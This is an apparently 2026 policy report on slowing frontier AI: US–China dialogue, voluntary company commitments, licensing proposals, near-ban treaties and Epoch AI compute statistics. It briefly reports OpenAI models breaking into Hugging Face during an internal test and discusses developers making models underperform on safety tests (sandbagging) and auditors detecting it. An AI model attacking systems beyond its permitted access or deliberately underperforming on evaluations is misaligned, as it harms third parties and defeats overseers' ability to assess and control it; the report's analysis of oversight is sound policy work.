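The next request went to the companies instead of the government. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

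Employees had asked the government to act and lawmakers had asked the companies to, but neither the government nor the companies could easily do so. Companies that agree to slow down together may break federal competition law. State lawmakers cannot waive that law or negotiate an agreement with China, which only the federal government can make. Congress could settle the domestic part by passing a licensing law.

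### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The employees' request depended on US support for an international effort, and the United States and China began talking about AI that September. It is unclear how much the statement contributed. It came before the talks, but so did the Hugging Face breach, a meeting between the two presidents in May and months of trade negotiations. Crediting the statement would require evidence that officials changed their plans because of it, and Altman's account of his White House conversations shows only that they heard the argument.

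The US and China held their first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quoted China's commerce ministry. Days later, President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit. President Donald Trump, who had begun to call AI "super intelligence", said that it would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China's position was the same. In public, Xi put more stress on safeguards and on keeping AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But both leaders had rebuffed calls from the US technology sector to slow down, as Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported.

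The visit ended on 25 September. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The channel might have been useful in July if the OpenAI models had broken into a Chinese company instead of an American one. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

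People on the Chinese side had a more detailed agenda in mind. Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, drew on conversations with someone involved in the negotiations. It lists three directions for the November round:

- common standards for classifying risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model;
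- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for a side that fails to report;
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

Agreed definitions and reporting duties would not slow anyone down. They could still be a first step towards stronger measures, because two states cannot enforce a limit on dangerous training before they agree on which training is dangerous.

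US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similarly modest aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

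Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

Bessent announced a more specific result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That may be why it was possible, since keeping a person in charge of a strike does not require either country to give up a more capable model. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed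 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as due that month. There appears to be no public report of a separate round by early December, or of any result. The governments may have treated the presidents' conversation as the dialogue, or may have missed the date. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

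Competition over hardware continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will be reluctant to license training runs in a way that makes its own companies lose their lead.

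### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump met the heads of the large US AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that day: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, and xAI, which had been absent in July (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

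Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the document has four points and emphasizes independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies also promised internal monitoring and oversight by their boards. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the commitment leaves room for federal legislation later. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions open.

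The Joint Commitment is the nearest thing to a domestic response to the July statement, but the employees had asked for tools to pace the whole frontier, across companies and countries. The six companies instead promised to manage risks within their own operations, and none of the four points limits how fast they may develop new models. This may explain why all six could sign, since each could keep its promises without falling behind the others. Independent audits might eventually help to verify a slowdown, if the auditors could see training runs and report on them to someone with the power to act.

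In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a further set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as principles for responsible, human-centred development. Companies have been much more willing to agree on how to develop AI responsibly than on how fast to develop it.

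### Public opinion and the data-centre protests

In a survey published in June 2026, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety. A person can hold that opinion without supporting any particular remedy. Pollsters would probably get different answers if they asked whether the United States should slow down even if China did not, or whether companies should need a government licence for their largest training runs. The survey therefore suggests that politicians could find an audience for a slowdown, but not that voters would accept the sacrifices it might require.

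Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that a movement called Team Human began pressing in the autumn for an international agreement to slow AI down. Earlier in the year, more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates had adopted a declaration calling for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

Protests over more local concerns coincided with a binding restriction on data centres. The Center for AI Safety reported that people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 US states on 18 July. People living near planned sites worried about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water. Around the same time, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halted construction of large new data centres in the state for one year, and several other states were considering similar laws.

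The timing does not prove that the protests caused the order. The order also does not limit training, since companies can build in other states and keep using their existing data centres. But a governor could impose it without the consent of any AI company or foreign government, because large data centres need land and power that a state controls. Humans First, the group that coordinated the protests, wanted each community to decide for itself and did not want a national or state-wide ban.

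## Proposed licensing schemes and how they would work

New York's governor could halt data-centre construction with a single order, because officials can see whether somebody is building. A licensing authority would have the harder job of deciding whether a training run was safe enough to go ahead, usually before the model existed. Proposals differ on how to decide this and on how large a run should be before a developer needs permission, with thresholds ranging from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

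### One training run from application to release

Suppose a country requires a licence for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a data centre it rents from a cloud company. The steps below come from several proposals because none covers the whole process in detail.

The cloud company would first register its cluster. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggested separate licences for hardware, training and release. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre that hosts frontier training, and OpenAI would then apply for its own licence to train there. The regulator would mainly check whether the site could protect a model from theft. A strict regulator might find no site to approve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company then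 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A company could try to avoid registration by splitting a training run across several smaller clusters, so the law would have to treat clusters working on the same run as one.

Next, the developer would declare how much compute it planned to use. It might lie about the total, and inspectors would have to detect that, but companies could also divide the work openly. Anderljung and colleagues point out that one company could publish a model trained just below the threshold and another could then train it further. They suggest minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. In this example, those requirements would begin at 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP, so a rule meant for a handful of developers would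 affect more companies.

The developer would then submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants submit similar documents. Belfield thinks the safety case should cover the capabilities the developer expects the model to have and how the developer will protect and test the model. Outside assessors could comment, but the regulator would decide, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

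The forecast of the model's abilities is the weakest part of a safety case. Anderljung and colleagues propose avoiding large jumps. A regulator could do this by limiting each new training run to a multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe, after adjusting for better training methods. Suppose that model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the limit is five times that amount. A new run four times as large would pass. But if training methods have become three times as efficient in the meantime, the new run is equivalent to one twelve times as large, and it would fail. The developer knows its own methods best, and it has a reason to understate how much they have improved.

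Smith saw three options for a US regulator. The first was the Commerce Department, which was already working on AI testing and on export controls for advanced hardware. The second was the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. The third was a new agency created by Congress. Any of them would need staff who understand machine learning, most of whom work in industry or universities. Smith thought speed might matter most, given how fast the technology is changing.

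An approval would normally come with conditions, such as tests at fixed points, limits on who can access the model and a duty to stop if a test reveals a specified danger. A regulator can't write conditions based on tests until someone has developed reliable ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because some of the obligations it lists depend on preparations it does not mention. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Without that preparation, the regulator would have to rely on tests that developers had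 designed for themselves.

Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Examiners could test these checkpoints, and the regulator could then decide whether training should continue. Under the 2026 framework, examiners would work inside AI companies, as Pentagon staff do in its contractors' factories.

Waiting for the results would be expensive. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the whole run would cost about $1.4 billion, or $10 million a day if it lasted 140 days. The developer would therefore press for a quick decision. It might also train the model to do badly on the tests (sandbagging). The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the developer's research for signs.

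After training, the developer would need one approval to use the model internally and another to release it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence required only for release would not have applied to them. Separate approval for internal use might not have helped either, because a regulator would want the developer to run such tests first. The earlier conditions would have to cover the tests themselves, including how well the developer isolates the model and who monitors it.

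Anderljung and colleagues describe four possible results of the assessment before release:

- If severe harm is very unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If the results are uncertain, the developer monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months, and does not pass its parameters to high-risk parties.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer checks who its customers are and blocks the dangerous uses.
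- If the developer cannot reliably reduce a severe risk, it keeps the model secure and unreleased, and considers deleting it.

A lighter assessment would follow every three months or so, since users discover new abilities in a model after its release. The developer should also be able to withdraw the model quickly, which is impossible once it has published the parameters.

If the developer broke a condition, the regulator could fine it or suspend or revoke its licence, and the developer would probably appeal to a court. Suspension would stop the training, but the developer would still have a partly trained model, and a fine might be small compared with the model's value. Belfield suggests a stronger penalty, in which the government would prevent the developer from accumulating large numbers of the advanced chips it needs for its whole business. A government might still hesitate to do this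 to a developer whose models its own agencies used every day.

### From a domestic licence to a chip agreement

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues named a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as one simple way to decide which models to regulate, but did not firmly recommend it. They suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as newer models did better on standard tests, to account for more efficient methods. In 2024, Belfield also used 10^26 FLOP, but expected the threshold to rise so that it would keep affecting only a few companies.

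Lowering the compute threshold over time keeps models of similar capability covered but requires more and more developers to get a licence. Raising it limits licensing to a few developers but exempts models that would once have needed a licence.

Belfield's domestic scheme would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs, then to submit risk assessments, and eventually to get approval. Rules on security, data-centre audits and release would become stricter over the same stages. The scheme relies on frontier training continuing to need vast amounts of compute, so that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train across many distant sites.

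An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set safeguards, inspect companies and data centres itself, and help countries share the technology's benefits. A rival proposal is for an International AI Organisation, whose inspectors would instead certify whether each country was regulating its own companies properly.

A Secure Chips Agreement would provide enforcement by barring countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. A government that refused to join would lose access to the hardware it needed to race, whereas staying out otherwise carries no penalty. The threat is weakest against a country that can make its own AI chips, as China does, and it works only while the chip-exporting countries act together. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades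 to build.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence, including a training licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. The essay Keep the Future Human gives an example scheme that caps training at 10^27 FLOP and running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second. The second cap would cover inference, which a training threshold does not. Under this scheme, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training cap, then set up oversight and licensing within about a year.

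### The case for a near ban

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think licensing would not be enough. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Dozens of existing models were trained with more than ten times that much compute. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

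Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the developer would report its code, data and planned compute to an international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site, so either country could veto it. The technical body would then monitor the training and could pause it. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, which would limit how much companies could improve the large models they already have.

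The treaty would require owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move it to a monitored facility. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own it. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training across many sites, because each could let somebody build a dangerous model with hardware that is harder to detect. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, signatories could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility.

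The researchers chose such a low threshold mainly because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Companies can use small experiments to predict a larger model's error rate, but MIRI points out that these predictions hold only if methods and data stay the same, and that nobody can tell from an error rate what a model can do. The compute needed for a given capability also falls about threefold a year by one estimate, and MIRI thinks the decline may be faster. At that rate, if the treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve roughly what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

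In late 2025, MIRI judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the way that concerned it, but might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving beginners substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard.

A low threshold is harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that inspectors would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips much more easily than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and that they probably could not reliably monitor every cluster of 16 chips. A cluster that small would need about 730 days to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, which might give inspectors time to find it. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and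 argued that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low. Another warned that politicians might dismiss a threshold so far below the 10^25 in EU law and the 10^26 in Californian law, but suspected that those figures were based more on politics than on safety analysis.

Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to licensing, which is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligent AI, meaning to make it reliably act on human values. If so, a licensing authority would have no sound basis for approving one, and a single wrong approval could be fatal. A government that agreed could still create a licence and refuse every application until better evidence appeared. But companies would keep applying, and the regulator might eventually give way.

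They also acknowledge the drawbacks of a ban. The world would lose useful AI and the United States would lose its lead, while inspections might expose secrets and governments might abuse their new powers. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or expects clear warnings before a failure becomes irreversible, has less reason to accept them. A near ban also loses the main advantage of a high threshold, because it would restrict university laboratories and need almost every country to take part.

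The table shows how three runs would fare under proposals that regulate by size.

| Proposal | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues (10^26 option) and Belfield | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| ControlAI | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval needed | Banned | Banned |

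### Rules on how companies use their chips

A developer can make progress without a giant training run by doing many smaller experiments and using its existing models to do research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed domestic rules that would slow this work too. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until one of its other rules is ready.

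One proposed scheme would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable, while the company continued to earn money from its existing models. Auditors would check that the customers were genuine. The company also could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on its customers' data, so that a friendly customer could not do its research for it.

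Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the results and most of the code from the share of compute they set aside for safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to get ahead would then also help its rivals. But too much openness could make the research less useful, since companies might keep their best methods out of it. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and adjust the publication rules before raising it.

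As an alternative to these shares, a rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would then usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would have the most effect if AI was speeding up research dramatically, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

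The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if a government could carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. At that rate, three companies would together create a 40% risk in about 17 months. In the group's example, the United States might reduce the risk from 75% at full speed to 40% while staying ahead of China. The group admits that this is enormous by ordinary standards, since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

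Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, it would depend on risk estimates that nobody knows how to check, and companies would press the assessors to lower them.

A licence could make any of these rules a condition. The regulator could then influence a company's research between large training runs, though it would need auditors inside the company all year.

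### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In this plan, the United States and China declare their compute and temporarily pause new training. After long negotiations, they resume training on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

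Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes that countries audit each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use AIs of that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the group behind the plan, report that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Plan A would therefore need national rules, which could include licences.

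*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see how everyone's compute was being used, but not how they would decide what to allow. A licensing procedure could fill part of that gap, but the two governments would still have to agree on a rule for runs that only one of them wants to approve. MIRI's draft requires both to approve, which favours whichever side wants to go slower.

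Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the world would continue to accumulate chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart faster and more dangerously than before. Plan A calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Forethought puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Forethought sees about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*.

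### Entrenched companies and political abuse

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. Established developers can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than a challenger can, and the regulator will already know them. Smith warned that complicated or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees, is also a risk, especially in AI, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

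Supporters of a high threshold can reply that a start-up would need no licence until it could pay for an enormous training run, and Belfield expects compliance to add only a small fraction to development costs. A high threshold protects small companies, but the licence would still hinder challengers just as they became large enough to compete with the leaders.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against abuses of market dominance. To reduce regulatory capture, they would have regulators consult independent experts and many interest groups, rotate staff between roles, and make former officials wait before working for companies they had overseen. Some of these remedies conflict with regulators' need for expertise. An engineer who would have to wait before returning to industry may not take a government job.

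*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants the government to set standards with advice from developers, rather than leave the rules to companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that regulating the uses of AI can be just as onerous as regulating the models, and is often more so. Supporters of regulating models argue that their approach puts the burden on developers and leaves users free.

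Governments could also abuse licensing powers. Anderljung and colleagues concede that narrow political interests or an authoritarian government could misuse the power to constrain AI. ARI thinks the US government's restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 amounted to a "de facto" licensing scheme. It wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for such decisions, with penalties that do not depend on "political whims". Officials can evidently block a model without a licensing law, so a well-written law could limit their discretion as well as add to it.

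A regulator's discretion depends on what it has to judge. The AI Futures Project argues that a government could not easily use compute shares to punish a company it disliked, because the same shares would apply to every frontier company and a breach would be fairly clear. Risk assessments are easier to abuse, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A licence that depends on a safety case has the same weakness, even if a precise compute threshold determines who must apply.

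Some people also fear that governments would end up monitoring ordinary computer users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and not phones or laptops. This argument applies even more strongly to a high-threshold licence, which would cover only runs needing thousands of such chips. It applies less well to MIRI's draft, under which a university might have to move its cluster to a monitored site.

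The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the training run can then go ahead, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous runs through. If the run has to wait, a government can block a company it dislikes by doing nothing. Requiring the regulator to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help with both problems, but the judges, like the regulator, would have to assess the risks of a model that did not yet exist.

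## How many training runs and clusters a threshold would catch

A regulator that receives five applications a year can study each training run closely, but with a hundred it would need a much larger staff or would approve most of them after a quick look. The threshold determines the initial number of applications, but that number changes quickly because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

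### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 10^20 per second and passes 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. In 100 days, roughly the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4, it reaches about 9 × 10^26. At the same speed per chip, the 16 chips that MIRI would allow outside monitored sites would reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower of its two thresholds, in about a week.

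| Chips | Total after 100 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 9 × 10^26 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^27 | 28 hours | 12 days |

An Nvidia H100 can realistically reach 10^15 operations per second, but only under favourable conditions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the chip's peak at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve 20–60% of the peak, a share known as utilisation. The table's figures are therefore based on 8-bit training at about 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to pass 10^26 FLOP instead of 12.

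Many newer chips are faster than the H100, so simply counting chips can mislead. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

### Models above each threshold

The total compute for a training run depends on the model and its data, while the hardware affects how long the run takes. Training a typical language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

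Many developers publish neither number. For some of their models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve for each test fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate would have put the model on the wrong side of a 10^25 threshold. A licensing authority would have the developers' own figures, but anyone choosing a threshold today has to rely on estimates like these.

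Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. The counts by developer's home country are as follows.

| Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), Nvidia (1) |
| China | 4 | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) |
| France | 2 | Mistral (2) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco (1) |

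Epoch AI considered only nine of the 33 estimates highly precise. For eight models it had no figure and inferred from their performance and their developers' resources that they had passed 10^25 FLOP. It also named 22 other models that might have passed it. By mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered at least a dozen developers in four countries.

Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and both were American. Grok-3, from xAI, took about 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range started at 5 × 10^25, so it may not have passed 10^26. The later Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, and none of the three models reached 10^27.

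Some developers have probably passed 10^27 FLOP since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that capacity would pass 10^27 FLOP in 66 days at the speed assumed above. If the size of the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it is now around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

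But a developer that has the chips doesn't have to use them all on one run. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 overall, including experiments. The largest run to date could therefore be well below 5 × 10^27, and a threshold on individual runs would miss the shift toward experiments.

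### The largest clusters and their owners

Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. The table lists the five with the most compute in late November 2026, and a Huawei site in China for comparison. The last column shows how much computation each could do in 100 days if its owner used the whole site for one training run.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
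|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,112,000 | 9.6 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 8.8 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 7.1 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 6.6 × 10^27 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 7.0 × 10^26 |

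Owners rarely devote a whole site to one run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI. Site sizes are also uncertain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The tracked sites held only about 44% of the world's AI compute in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so many smaller sites are missing from the data.

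Even so, the gap between the American sites and Horinger is much larger than these errors. Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Horinger could still pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^27 in about five months, if Huawei's chips run as efficiently as the calculation assumes.

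Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Google, the largest owner, held about 25% of the world total at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimates imply shares of about 17% for Microsoft, 13% for Amazon, 11% for Meta and 5% for Oracle.

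The companies that train frontier models often rent their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. All of these estimates except SpaceXAI's are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Still, each of these four companies had far more than it needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. SpaceXAI, which had the least, could have completed one in 19 days by using every chip.

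These figures are quickly becoming outdated. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Forecasts for fixed thresholds

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would pass various compute thresholds. It first projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment in chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of a run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below.

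Based on recent trends, Epoch AI expected a total of about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. It expected the first models above 10^27 FLOP about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 of them by 2030. It expected the first model above 10^28 FLOP in 2028.

Epoch AI also modelled two more extreme scenarios. If investment levelled off after the clusters then under construction, and only one or two developers kept spending at that level, about 10 models would pass 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investors became convinced that AI was about to automate much of the economy, the figures would be 80 and 528. The first model above 10^28 could come as early as 2027 or as late as 2029. So the forecast that the number of models above the threshold will rise is much more reliable than the specific figures.

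The number of licence applications could differ from any of these totals. Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements once. For example, DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so the two count as one. A law that required a new licence for substantial further training would produce more applications. The law would also cover models that developers never announce, which the forecast leaves out. But some developers would stop just below the threshold to avoid applying, and Epoch AI did not model how companies would react to regulation.

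A threshold would catch fewer developers than models. The 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers. At the same ratio, the 80 models that Epoch AI expected above 10^26 by 2028 would come from about 29 developers.

Growth in the computing power used by the largest training runs might also slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as the largest runs. Those runs can outpace chip sales only by taking a growing share of the world's chips or by lasting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Developers could reach that limit around 2027. If growth did slow, a fixed threshold would go out of date more slowly.

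### A fixed number or a share of the largest run

A government could avoid constantly revising the threshold by tying it to the largest run so far. It could, for example, require a licence for any run above a tenth of that size. According to Epoch AI's forecast, a typical year since 2010 has produced three notable models above that level. On the long-term trend, the number would rise to 11 in 2030, compared with a total of more than 200 above a fixed 10^26 FLOP. In the most extreme scenario, it would rise to 56, because many more developers would keep close to the leader.

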